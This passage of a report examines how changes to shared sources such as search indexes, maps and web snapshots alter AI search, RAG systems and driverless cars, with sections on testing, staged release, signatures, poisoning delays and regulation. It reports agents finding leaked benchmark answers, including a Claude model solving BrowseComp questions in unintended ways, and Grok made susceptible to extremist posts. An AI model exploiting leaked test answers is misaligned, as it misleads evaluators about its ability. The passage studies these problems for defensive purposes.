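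A dependency can be unstable even when one company owns both systems. Google owned the search engine and Flu Trends, but the search team was improving its product for users, while the flu estimates depended on those users' habits staying the same. Combining Flu Trends with a second source, the CDC's older figures, cut the average error by about half.

### The end of Google's 100-results option

Until 14 September 2025, anyone could add "num=100" to the address of a Google search and get 100 results at once. Google removed the option without notice, according to PPC Land (2025). Programs that kept using it received only ten results, even if the pages and their order had not changed, and companies that track search rankings needed ten times as many queries. The marketing agency Brafton reports that Google told Search Engine Land the option was "not something that we formally support".

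ChatGPT began to cite Reddit far less at about the same time. Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) tracked more than 230,000 prompts weekly. ChatGPT cited Reddit in close to 60% of its answers in early August and in about 10% by mid-September. The share citing Wikipedia fell from roughly 55% to under 20%. Many marketers concluded that ChatGPT had been using Google's 100-results option to reach pages far down the list, where Reddit threads often appear.

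Nobody has shown that this is what happened. Only about a third of Reddit's Google rankings in Semrush's data were in places 21 to 100, so losing those places would hardly remove five-sixths of the citations. This objection isn't conclusive, because ChatGPT's searches may differ from the ones in that data. Sergei Rogulin of Semrush thinks that OpenAI deliberately reduced its reliance on a few sites, but he offers no direct evidence, and Semrush concedes that its data don't show the reason. Google's AI Mode and Perplexity had no comparable collapse, which suggests that the cause was specific to ChatGPT but is compatible with both explanations.

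Later evidence makes it less likely that ChatGPT simply depended on Google's ranking. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) recorded the searches that a small ChatGPT model wrote and ran the same searches on Google. They found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT's search had retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results. But they ran this test a year after the change and through OpenAI's developer interface, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT searched in September 2025.

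The size of the fall also depends on what one counts. In the month after Google's change, Reddit was still the second most-cited site on ChatGPT, with 1.2% of all citations, according to figures from the marketing company Profound in Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). An answer can cite many pages, so a site's share of citations is much lower than the share of answers that cite it.

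Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell again in August 2026, from an average of 3.83% to 0.52% within about two weeks, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch, the monitoring company that collected the data, couldn't rule out a fault in its collection. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT started aiming more of its searches at particular websites on 8 August, but the main collapse came six days later. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, looked for a change in ChatGPT's hidden instructions that would discourage the use of Reddit and found none. In both years, outsiders could date the change fairly well but couldn't explain it.

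### Old instructions in Grok's reading code

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, reads users' posts on the social network X and replies to them. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, made at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update brought back deprecated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts and made it susceptible to those with extremist views. xAI said the fault was independent of the language model. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and said it would publish Grok's new system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives.

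If xAI is right, Grok's behaviour changed because new code gave extremist posts already on X more influence over its replies, and neither the model nor the source needed to change. This wasn't strictly a silent behaviour shift, because xAI had changed the software. But someone who saw only Grok's replies couldn't have distinguished it from a change in what people were posting.

The explanation comes entirely from xAI and may be incomplete. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The two changes came within days of each other, so Grok's posts alone can't show how much each contributed. xAI could find out by giving Grok the same posts to respond to again with only one of the changes in place.

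### Asking AI search the same question again

Several audits from 2025 and 2026 repeat the same questions to AI search services and measure what changes. The usual measure for citations is the Jaccard index,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which divides the number of sources that two answers share by the number of different sources in both together. If two answers cite five sites each and have three in common, they cite seven sites in total, and J is 3/7, or 0.43. For the answers themselves, auditors check whether both name the same items, and whether they put the same one first.

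*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared successive AI summaries that Google wrote for the same query. Only 0.24% of the pairs cited exactly the same set of pages, and only 0.06% had the same text. These figures are weak evidence of change over time unless we also know how often two summaries requested a minute apart would differ.

In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put 32 questions from Swiss consumers' searches to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity every day from late January to 20 March 2026. Shortly afterwards, they asked each question up to ten times in quick succession.

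| Average overlap of cited sources (J) | From one day to the next | Repeats within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Selling property | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Sporting goods | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Telecommunications | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The columns are almost the same, so most of the day-to-day change appears to be random. If both days' lists are equally long, an overlap (J) of 0.35 means that 2J/(1 + J), or 52%, of yesterday's sources are still there today. About 48% of the sources therefore change each day, rather than the roughly 65% that Schulte and colleagues infer from the same overlap.

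The brands mentioned in the answers agreed more from one day to the next (0.45–0.59) than between repeats within a day (0.33–0.48). Passing time can't make answers more alike, so the two sets of answers must have differed in some other way, which makes the comparison between them somewhat less reliable.

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, provide a better estimate of the random part. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions, repeating each one 50 times within minutes for each service and country, and collected 60,000 answers. Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. Different search results explain only some of this. Even when two ChatGPT answers came from the same search query and cited the same sites, their lists agreed at only 0.82 on a scale where 1 means full agreement, compared with 0.73 for all pairs of ChatGPT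 answers. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found the opposite in Reddit searches, where the same query often retrieved different sources but the answers stayed similar. An auditor therefore has to measure sources and answers separately.

Real change becomes visible over longer periods. Chen and Koudas asked 651 questions about American home internet every day for 90 days, always requesting the same named models. They counted how often the services cited each page in successive two-week periods. Then they measured how much of the variation in citation counts among pages of the same website was shared between two periods.

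| Shared variation in citations | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks later | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Ten weeks later | 14% | 29% | 0% |

Within a single two-week period, 63–67% of the variation was repeatable, so the decline is far too large to be chance. The figures for Perplexity are less reliable, since it cited nothing in 96% of its answers. These results are compatible with those of Schulte and colleagues, because random variation hides any drift from one day to the next, but over ten weeks the drift adds up and the random variation averages out.

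Even when the model name stays the same, the cause of the drift is unclear. Publishers may have changed their pages, or the services may have changed their indexes, their ranking or the code that writes the searches. A provider may also have altered the model without renaming it. A change that coincides with an announced model update can also have another cause. According to Promptwatch's *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3* (2026), ChatGPT began to cite fewer sources per answer around the release of GPT-5.3 on 4 March 2026, but the drop affected all the ChatGPT models Promptwatch tracked. Someone who only compared answers from before and after the release would mistake a change in the search system for an effect of the new model. Schulte and colleagues collected daily answers both before and after this date.

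### One model, two snapshots

To isolate the effect of the source, an operator can run the same model with the same prompt and settings on an old and a new snapshot. The model has to answer each question at least twice on each snapshot, because some answers would change anyway. The effect of the update is then

excess change = disagreement between snapshots − disagreement between repeats on one snapshot

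Ning and Li used this method in the experiment with the larger collection of web pages. Answers based on different snapshots disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but even answers based on the same snapshot disagreed 10.9% of the time, so the update added only about ten percentage points. Asking each question just once before and once after the update would have made its effect look about twice as large as it was.

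The experiment also shows why accuracy changed so little. Of 800 paired answers, 46 went from matching the reference answer to not matching it, and 34 went the other way, for a net loss of 12 matches, or 1.5% of the pairs. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to another, which doesn't affect a score that counts only matches.

The size of the effect varies with the questions. On 200 questions from a second set, TriviaQA, the excess was only about two points, and accuracy rose slightly. Ning and Li tested only one way of enlarging one collection, so a routine weekly refresh might change far fewer answers. Most answers stayed the same even though, on average, only 1.2 of the eight retrieved documents were the same before and after the enlargement.

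If the model has also been updated, the operator needs four runs instead of two, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new snapshot, because the two changes can interact. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong with the old model and old snapshot, 6% after either change alone, and 12% after both. Two teams that each tested only their own update would expect about 7% after both.

*Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) argues for the same control in AI search, which is to vary the retrieval within one model while holding the prompt, permitted output length and collection period steady. Outsiders usually can't do this with a live service, because they can't go back to last month's index. But they can turn off the search and give a model a fixed set of pages. Chen and Koudas did this for 100 questions, showing each model the same eight sources in different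 orders. The small ChatGPT model cited a source in 60% of its answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Position made almost no difference for Gemini's model. Reordering the same retrieved pages can therefore change one service's answers while barely affecting another's.

### When several systems rely on one source

People sometimes check one AI system's answer against another's. This works well only if the systems make their mistakes independently. Suppose three systems are each wrong 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.02³ of cases, or 8 per million. If one shared source causes all the errors, all three are wrong together in 2% of cases, which is 2,500 times as often.

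Most real systems fall between these extremes. Let s be the chance that the shared source is wrong and misleads all three, and u the chance that any one system fails for reasons of its own. The chance that all three are wrong is

P = s + (1 − s)u³

The table keeps each system's total error rate at 2% and varies only how much of it comes from the shared source.

| Share of each system's errors caused by the shared source | Cases per million in which all three are wrong |
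|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 1% | 208 |
| 10% | 2,006 |
| 50% | 10,001 |
| All | 20,000 |

Even if the shared source causes only one error in 100, joint failures become 26 times as common. Measuring each system's accuracy separately can't reveal this, because every row of the table has the same accuracy.

A better source can therefore make joint failures more common. Suppose the three systems have separate sources, then all switch to a new one that cuts each one's error rate from 2% to 1%. If the remaining errors all come from the new source, joint failures rise from 8 to 10,000 per million. Sculley and colleagues similarly warned that improving one model in a combination can make the combination worse if the remaining errors become more strongly correlated.

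HERE has supplied maps for both Mercedes-Benz's and BMW's automated driving systems, so a wrong entry in its data could cause cars of both brands to make the same mistake at the same place. A driver who saw two makes of car take the same wrong lane might reasonably conclude that the lane was open.

AI search services appear to differ in both their sources and their answers. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), which reviews several audits, describes sources that vary between services, although citations also concentrate on a limited number of sites. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that answers differed more between services than when the same service was asked again. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini listed Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it.

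But even different citations may all go back to one press release or one attacker. To judge how far to trust the services' agreement, a user would have to trace each cited page to its original source, which takes longer than asking a fourth chatbot.

Systems that load the same update can all start to fail on the same day, unless the supplier releases it in stages. This timing makes a shared failure worse because the alternatives may also be failing when users most need them.

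## How updates can be tested, delayed and reversed

An operator can test a new snapshot before the system reads it, much as a software company tests a new release. But the result applies only to that snapshot, and the world keeps changing during testing.

### Test results go out of date

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores for the same results changed over time. The researchers gave AI agents 77 everyday tasks on the live web, such as finding a studio to rent. A language model scored the results, partly by checking the pages that the agents had cited. When the researchers had the same saved results scored again, the average fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Some of the fall may come from pages that had become inaccessible, which count as unverified rather than wrong.

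When three agents did the tasks again a month later, their scores showed no systematic decline, although their old answers no longer matched the web. The approved answers in an operator's own tests can also go out of date. If the approved answer to "What does delivery cost?" is a year old and the price has since changed, a system that reads the current price list will be marked wrong for giving the correct price.

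### The live web or a fixed collection

A test on the live web includes everything users depend on, but nobody can repeat it exactly. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that important changes to websites take a long time to appear, that testers can't control them, and that sites increasingly block automated visitors. Saving the pages helps only partly. *LongSearchEval* (2026) keeps excerpts of what its agents read, but the same addresses may later show different content.

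The alternative is a fixed collection of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides one for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The researchers had a model look for pages that supported each known answer, had 14 students check these pages for more than 400 hours in total, and then added misleading pages on similar subjects. The finished benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

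Because the documents were fixed, the researchers could change one part at a time. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a keyword search and 70.1% with a search that compares embeddings. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% and 35.4% with the same two searches, but 93.5% when it received all the supporting documents directly. Most of GPT-4.1's errors therefore came from failing to find the evidence, which would have been hard to establish in a live test.

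A fixed collection has its own biases. Chen and colleagues dropped 137 questions because they couldn't copy at least one of the pages needed, so the collection underrepresents pages that disappear or block visitors. Its size also affects accuracy. When they added millions of educational pages, a small model's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding search but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with the keyword search. They describe the larger collection as roughly ten times the original size, but their figures make it nearly 100 times as large. The embedding search was still more accurate, so comparisons between methods may hold for a larger source better than the scores do.

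Fixed collections can also be much larger. *CORE* (2026) uses one with 553 million documents. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers a service that searches stored copies of the web and returns the stored page even if the original has changed or disappeared.

### Agents that find the test answers

An agent tested on the live web may find the test itself, a problem that Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) identified in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. Exam sites, forums and dataset hosts publish many test questions with their answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for such pages in the searches that agents made for six sets of medical questions. On one set, taken from Indian entrance exams, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found about a quarter of the questions along with their answers. Its accuracy rose from 19% to 79% in the step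 after it found them. Gemini Deep Research opened pages of this kind for 60 of 100 questions from American licensing exams.

The effect on scores is much smaller than these rates suggest. Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could answer nearly all the questions without the leaked answers. On a set of 149 questions, Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raises scores by up to 4 percentage points. That figure appears to come from comparing all the questions with those for which no suspicious site came up, and the two groups may not be equally hard. The researchers detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149, which would explain at most two points.

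Anthropic made an even smaller correction after publishing results for Claude Opus 4.6, when it found 11 BrowseComp questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company blocked the leaking pages and ran those questions again. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Blocking works only for known leaks. Wang and colleagues recommend fixed collections and search logs that outsiders can inspect.

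A model may also remember the answer from its training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) avoids this with 335 questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before it was built. Without search, every model tested got less than 2% right. With search, 11 models scored 28–43%, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard. The ranking also changed, and the model that came last on BrowseComp came sixth on LiveBrowseComp. These questions will become less useful once newer models have learned the facts.

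*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score on one fixed collection doesn't measure robustness. It suggests measuring robustness by testing the same system under several conditions chosen in advance, such as the live web, one snapshot and a series of dated snapshots.

| Test | What the operator learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
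| Live web | Whether the whole system works today | Why a score changed, and whether it will last |
| One fixed collection | Which model or search method does better on the same documents | How the system copes with new, altered or missing pages |
| Several dated snapshots | How much the answers vary as the source changes | The effect of changes unlike those in the snapshots |
| Questions about recent facts | Whether the system can find what the model doesn't know | How it does on older or more ordinary questions |

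For a company with its own index, a series of dated snapshots is probably the best basis for approving updates, with a smaller live test to catch problems that don't show up in the snapshots.

### Steps from a new snapshot to full use

An operator that controls its copy can use pinning, which means fixing the system to one tested snapshot until a newer one is approved. A careful update then has six steps:

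1. Check that the new snapshot comes from the expected supplier and that nobody has altered it on the way.
2. Compare it with the old snapshot and list what was added, changed or removed.
3. Run fixed test questions or simulated drives on both.
4. Release the new snapshot to a few users or vehicles.
5. Monitor them alongside a group that still uses the old one.
6. Extend the release, or return to the old snapshot.

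An AI search service can't pin the open web. It can only limit its searches to chosen sites and save the pages it reads.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. That isn't enough for updates, because an attacker could keep sending last year's map, whose signature is still valid. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for securing software updates, therefore divides the work among four roles, each with its own key or keys:

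- The targets role signs a list of the files, with the size and hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.
- The snapshot role signs the version numbers of the lists that belong together, so an attacker can't combine old and new parts.
- The timestamp role regularly signs a notice that identifies the latest snapshot.
- The root role specifies which keys to trust for the other roles, and can replace a stolen one.

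In a road map, the snapshot role would prevent an attacker from joining a new junction to an old neighbouring section whose roads no longer meet it. Signed lists also carry an expiry date, according to The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*, so a system can detect when someone is withholding updates. Signing needn't be slow either, since some software collections are updated every few minutes, according to The Update Framework.

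Uptane, a standard for updating vehicle software, uses the same roles on two separate servers. One holds the signed files, and the other specifies which files each vehicle should install. The design assumes that an attacker may take over either server, but not both. A carmaker could also deliver maps this way, using the second server to assign a new map to only a few cars.

Neither system can show that an entry is true. TUF treats the files as "opaque", and Uptane explicitly excludes malicious content inside a trusted package. If a surveyor puts a lane in the wrong place, the map can still carry a valid signature. The unauthorized edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map would also have passed if the editor had been allowed to sign changes. Signatures are most useful where there are few suppliers and the operator has good reason to trust them. On the open web, a valid signature from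 an unknown site proves only that the page came from that site.

### Testing the changes

A list of differences between the old and new versions can reveal a faulty update before anyone tests it. If a weekly map update normally changes 0.5% of road segments and the latest one changes 12%, someone should find out why.

Rare faults are harder to detect. Suppose an update spoils one answer in 1,000. A test with 1,000 random questions has a 63% chance of including at least one spoiled answer, and it takes about 3,000 questions to reach 95%. Testing only questions about the changed documents can miss faults, because a new page can push an unrelated warning out of the top-k. It takes less computation to run only the search for many thousands of past questions on both snapshots, then use the same-model comparison described earlier on the questions whose retrieved documents differ.

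If a developer tests a new map in simulation by replaying an old recording, the cameras still show the old road, so a correct update to a junction looks like a conflict between map and sensors. If the developer instead generates the simulated street from the new map, the two will agree even if the map is wrong. Such a simulation can show how the software drives on the new layout, but the developer needs a new recording or a visit to check whether the layout is real.

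### Releasing to a few, and going back

Tests before release can also be too optimistic. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the ranking of goods in online sales. In one round, the offline estimate was an 18.2% rise in the value of goods sold, but the live result was a 3.6% fall. In a later round, the estimate was a 41.6% rise and the live result was a 9.2% rise. The system changed a ranking rather than a source, but a new snapshot of a source could also do worse live than in tests, because users' questions and circumstances differ from those in the test.

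Releasing an update to a small group first tests a change only if someone in the group encounters it. Suppose an operator sends a new map to 40 of its 4,000 cars, and each car has a 2% chance of passing an altered junction on a given day. The chance that none of the 40 passes it that day is 45% (0.98⁴⁰). Sending the test cars to the junction would be much faster than waiting.

To return a RAG system to the old snapshot, the operator also has to restore the matching embedding network, or questions and documents will no longer be comparable. TUF and Uptane are designed to stop attackers from reinstalling old versions, so an operator using them would normally have to reissue the old content under a new version number. A full rollback also brings back every error the update corrected, so if only one entry is bad, blocking it is usually safer.

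No rollback can undo an answer that a user has already acted on. There seem to be no published figures on how often staged release catches a faulty map or index update, or how long operators take to reverse one. The case for staged release rests mainly on experience with software.

### Aviation's 28-day cycle

Aviation has long updated shared data on a fixed schedule. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight computers and charts must all use the same information, according to *Aeronautical Information Regulation and Control (AIRAC)* from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Important changes to routes, procedures and runways therefore take effect only on agreed dates 28 days apart, which ICAO lists for 2020 to 2029.

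Under ICAO's *Annex 15* (2018), national information services send out a change at least 42 days before it takes effect, and it must reach users at least 28 days before. Once in effect, it stays the same for at least another 28 days, unless it is temporary. ICAO says flight computers often need the data 20 days ahead because suppliers have to convert, distribute and load it. Changes are checked even earlier, and Airservices Australia requires those who propose one to leave time for verification and validation before its cut-off date.

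The companies that convert navigation data follow DO-200B, a quality standard from the American standards body RTCA. It requires them to define how accurate, complete and timely the data must be, to control each processing step, and to be able to trace an entry to its origin. Regulators issue letters of acceptance to suppliers that comply, and Jeppesen, a large supplier, publishes its letters. But the standard mainly protects data from corruption during processing. If a national authority publishes a wrong but plausible coordinate, a compliant supplier may pass it on unchanged.

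AI developers could copy the traceability and the checks, but the schedule would work less well for them. Aviation data can be 42 days old and still correct because the authorities delay the change itself until everyone has the new data. Shops change prices without waiting for chatbots to update, a burst water main closes a road without notice, and a page that changes every hour would go through 1,008 versions in 42 days.

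The schedule would suit planned changes, such as new speed limits, redrawn provinces or freeway construction. A city could publish them in advance with a start date, and a car would switch to the new entry on that day.

### How long to wait

When a source has no update schedule, an operator can hold back new entries for a while and drop any that the source removes in the meantime. This gives others time to discover poisoned entries, but it also makes the operator's copy less current.

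As an invented example, suppose the source removes poisoned entries after two days on average, with the same chance of removal at every moment. After w days, it will have removed a share of 1 − e^(−w/2). If genuine entries change at a rate of 0.05 a day, then by the freshness formula, waiting w days leaves 1 − e^(−0.05w) of them out of date.

| Wait | Poisoned entries avoided | Genuine entries out of date |
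|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1 day | 39% | 5% |
| 3 days | 78% | 14% |
| 7 days | 97% | 30% |
| 14 days | 99.9% | 50% |

The best wait depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let P be the total harm if the system used all the poisoned entries, and G the total harm if all the genuine entries were out of date. With an average time to removal m and a rate of change r, the expected harm is

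H(w) = P e^(−w/m) + G (1 − e^(−rw))

If poisoned entries disappear faster than genuine ones change, this is lowest at

w* = ln( P / (G m r) ) / (1/m − r)

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number. With the figures above, three days is about right when P is 0.4 times G. If one entry in 1,000 is poisoned, that means a poisoned entry does about 400 times as much harm as an outdated one. If it does less than 100 times as much, the operator shouldn't wait at all.

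How well a delay works depends heavily on how quickly false content is removed. If volunteers correct false edits to an encyclopedia after 30 minutes on average, a three-hour wait avoids 99.8% of them and leaves only 0.6% of genuine entries out of date. The wait would also defeat most edits timed to be live just as the snapshot is taken. But waiting doesn't help if the attacker owns the website, because nobody will remove the page.

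Waiting also relies on someone else looking for errors. If people discover a poisoned software manual only when it misleads their coding agents, and every operator waits three days before using a new version, the discovery may come three days later. Measurements of how long poisoned entries survive in real retrieval sources would make it much easier to choose how long to wait, but they are hard to find.

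### A fast channel for urgent changes

If a map update is held for three days, an eight-hour lane closure will be over long before the update is released. Urgent updates therefore need a separate channel with fewer checks. Aviation also has a separate channel for urgent changes. According to Flying magazine, some chart changes take effect on a set date, while certain notices to pilots apply as soon as they arrive.

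The same speed attracts attackers, who would rather send a false report through a channel that takes two minutes than one that takes three days. Attackers used a fast channel to create the false traffic jams in Waze.

An operator can limit the damage from fast entries by restricting what they can do. A fast entry could close a road but not open one, or withdraw a page about a medicine but not change the dosage. Each entry could expire after a few hours unless someone renews it. An attacker could then use fast entries to make the system more cautious, but not to send a car into roadworks.

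Too much caution can also be harmful. False closures could cut off a hospital or strand a fleet, and a company could try to get a competitor's page withdrawn. Limiting the number of closures per hour would reduce the harm from false ones, but a flood may close 200 roads at once, and the limit would then block true warnings when drivers most need them. Signed reports from road agencies could be exempt from the limit, while reports from the public would need confirmation. An attacker could still send false reports by taking over an agency's account, but there are fewer of these accounts and they are easier to protect.

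### When the source is missing, expired or contradicted

The Update Framework (TUF) can detect that a system isn't receiving updates, but it leaves the response to the application. The developer has to decide in advance, based on the task, whether the system should fall back on something else, restrict what it does, ask a person or stop.

| Problem | Driverless car | Assistant that answers from documents |
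|---|---|---|
| The source is missing | Use the last valid copy, and start no trips in areas without one | Explain that the source is unavailable, and label any answer from the model's memory |
| The copy has expired | Avoid the affected roads, or drive only where the sensors are enough | Show the date, and decline questions about current prices or rules |
| Another source contradicts it | Slow down, take the more cautious reading and contact remote staff | Give both claims with their dates, or refer the question to an employee |

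GM's expiry rule for Super Cruise is one such restriction. Stopping is often the safest choice for software that trades shares or answers questions, but a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger.

A model's memory is a less reliable fallback than it seems. *LiveBrowseComp* reports one of the few measurements of this. Six models answered BrowseComp questions without search, and on average they solved 26.1% at least once in four attempts. When they were given a search tool whose index contained none of the documents that supported the answer, the average dropped to 6.2%, and one model fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models searched for support for their own guesses, didn't find it and often followed misleading documents instead.

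This resembles a damaged source more than a missing one, because the misleading documents were still there. The score also counts only correct answers, so a reply that no evidence was found scored as badly as a false answer, although the first is much better for a user. Still, the experiment shows that a model with a poor source can do worse than the same model with none. An operator could therefore turn the search off when the source fails a check, at least for facts that rarely change.

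There seem to be no comparable published results for driverless cars that lose their map or receive an expired one. Developers could produce them in simulation by removing parts of the map or making them out of date, then counting how often the car slows, stops safely or drives on.

Asking a person works only if someone has time to answer. Before the strike on Minab, officers reportedly bypassed repeated alerts about old intelligence. A bad update can also produce thousands of requests at once. If it causes 4,000 cars to send help requests within the same hour, and 50 remote staff need three minutes for each, the staff can help only 1,000 cars in that hour. The other 3,000 need a safe place to wait.

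## Who is responsible when someone else's update causes harm

Even a carefully tested update can cause harm, and the error may have passed through several organizations before it does. Suppose a town lowers a speed limit. A mapping company should record the change, a carmaker should send the new map to its cars, and a driver or taxi fleet then relies on it. Each knows about a different part of the process.

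| | What it can see | What it can change | Its usual duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source owner, such as a road agency or web publisher | The facts it publishes, but rarely who relies on them | The original entry | Some agencies must publish data; a web publisher usually owes AI users nothing in particular |
| Map or index supplier | Its own copy, and errors that customers report | What it copies, checks and passes on | Mostly what its contract promises |
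| System developer | How the system weighs the source against other inputs | The model, the code and the fallback | Under vehicle rules, the safety of the whole system |
| Operator | Complaints, incidents and local conditions | Where and when the system runs, and often which sources it reads | To follow the instructions and monitor the system |

Waymo is listed in every row except the first, so it can hardly blame a supplier for its map. With GM's Super Cruise, the supplier, the developer and the driver are different parties, and each could blame another.

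### Speed limits and the carmaker's duty

The EU has unusually specific rules on map data for intelligent speed assistance, a system that warns drivers who exceed the speed limit or slows the car down. All new cars in the EU must have it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) allows the system to read the limit from road signs, a map or both. The system must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance in a test drive and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. A car driven 15,000 km a year could have the wrong limit for 1,500 km and still meet the standard. The requirement applies only where signs are undamaged and visible and the weather is clear.

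The carmaker has to meet this standard whoever made the map. It must assess whether the map data are reliable enough throughout the EU and make the version easy to check. HERE sells carmakers a speed-limit map designed for these rules, according to Highways News' *HERE launches Intelligent Speed Assistance map for carmakers*, but buying it doesn't transfer the duty to HERE.

The carmaker must also keep the system this reliable for 14 years after it builds the car. It has to offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years and for a reasonable fee after that. In years eight to 14, the carmaker is still responsible for the system's reliability but can't make the owner buy updates. If each road segment changes once in ten years on average, as in the earlier freshness example, a map last updated in year seven would be right for only about half the segments by year 14. A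 camera that reads signs would correct some of these errors.

The driver is responsible too. The user instructions must explain that the driver has to obey the actual limit, whatever the system displays. If the system only assumes a limit, it must show a question mark beside the number. This division of responsibility is sensible when a driver can read the sign and override the system, but a passenger in a driverless taxi can do neither.

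Only road agencies know about a new speed limit from the start. In *New legislation will boost availability of digital speed limit information*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, welcomed an EU proposal to make member states supply speed-limit data for their entire road networks. This would give mapmakers an official source to check against, though an agency can also enter the wrong number.

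### Whether a map update is a software update

UNECE, the UN commission whose vehicle regulations many countries apply, sets rules for updating vehicle software in *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). The regulation's definitions don't mention maps, but they define software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of digital data and instructions. A map file stored in the car is digital data, so installing a new version appears to be a software update. A live traffic message is harder to classify as an update, because the car reads it once and discards it. These are interpretations of the definition, and an approval authority could disagree.

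If the regulation covers a map update, the manufacturer must record the update's purpose, list the systems it may affect and confirm that it passed verification and validation. The manufacturer must also assess whether the update affects the vehicle's type approval, the official permission to sell that model. One criterion is whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle.

That criterion is awkward for maps because, on a strict reading, every new map could invalidate the earlier results, and a carmaker that updates its map weekly couldn't repeat its approval tests every week. A more workable reading is that the results still count if the manufacturer can show that they hold for maps of the same kind. Moving a lane line by 20 cm would then need no new approval, but adding the first tunnels to the map of a system tested only on open roads might. UNECE's guidance on the regulation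 is not binding, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026).

### Maps in the rules for driverless vehicles

The EU also has separate rules for vehicles without a driver, such as shuttles in a fixed area. The original version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, lists "Maps and positioning" among the major components that a manufacturer must describe. This entry may refer to hardware rather than map data. When asked about it during drafting, the EU's Joint Research Centre answered that it described hardware, including the navigation system, according to comments published by the European Commission (2021). The next entry in the final list is "Other hardware", which supports that reading.

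Other parts of the regulation matter more when a map is wrong. The vehicle must detect and respond appropriately to roadworks, traffic signs and road markings within the conditions it is designed for, so a manufacturer can't meet this requirement just by showing that its supplier left a closure off the map. The manufacturer must also keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk throughout its life.

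An investigator may still struggle to find out what the map showed. The vehicle has to record certain events, such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres, with the time, position and software version, but the rules don't separately require it to record the map version. If the map doesn't count as software, a manufacturer could comply without keeping the one record that would show whether the map was out of date. The speed-assistance rules, which cover a much less risky system, do require the map version to be easy to check.

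A wider UN regulation isn't in force yet. UNECE's vehicle forum approved it in June 2026, and it would require manufacturers to have their safety management audited, monitor vehicles in use and store data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to the participating countries on 30 July. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. A parallel global regulation doesn't automatically apply in the United States, where the government would first have to put it through its own rule-making process, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

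Regulation 185 relies more on safety management, monitoring and a safety case than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A manufacturer will therefore probably have to justify its map data in that argument, rather than meet a set accuracy or refresh interval.

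UL 4600, a voluntary American standard whose main author was Philip Koopman, takes the same approach. Its safety case covers the whole system over its life, including the data it relies on, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy for a map. This lets a developer compensate for an old map with good sensors, which a fixed limit on map age wouldn't allow. But approval then depends heavily on how critically the assessor reads the safety case. An assessor who never asks what happens between a road closure and the next map update may approve a safety case that doesn't address that period.

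Regulators are still working out how to divide responsibility. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom presented a paper on approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier could then have its system audited once for several carmakers, but the United Kingdom warned that information could be withheld and legal responsibility could be unclear. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the European Commission proposed the same month to separate operators' duties from manufacturers' and to require a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would be useful after a bad map update.

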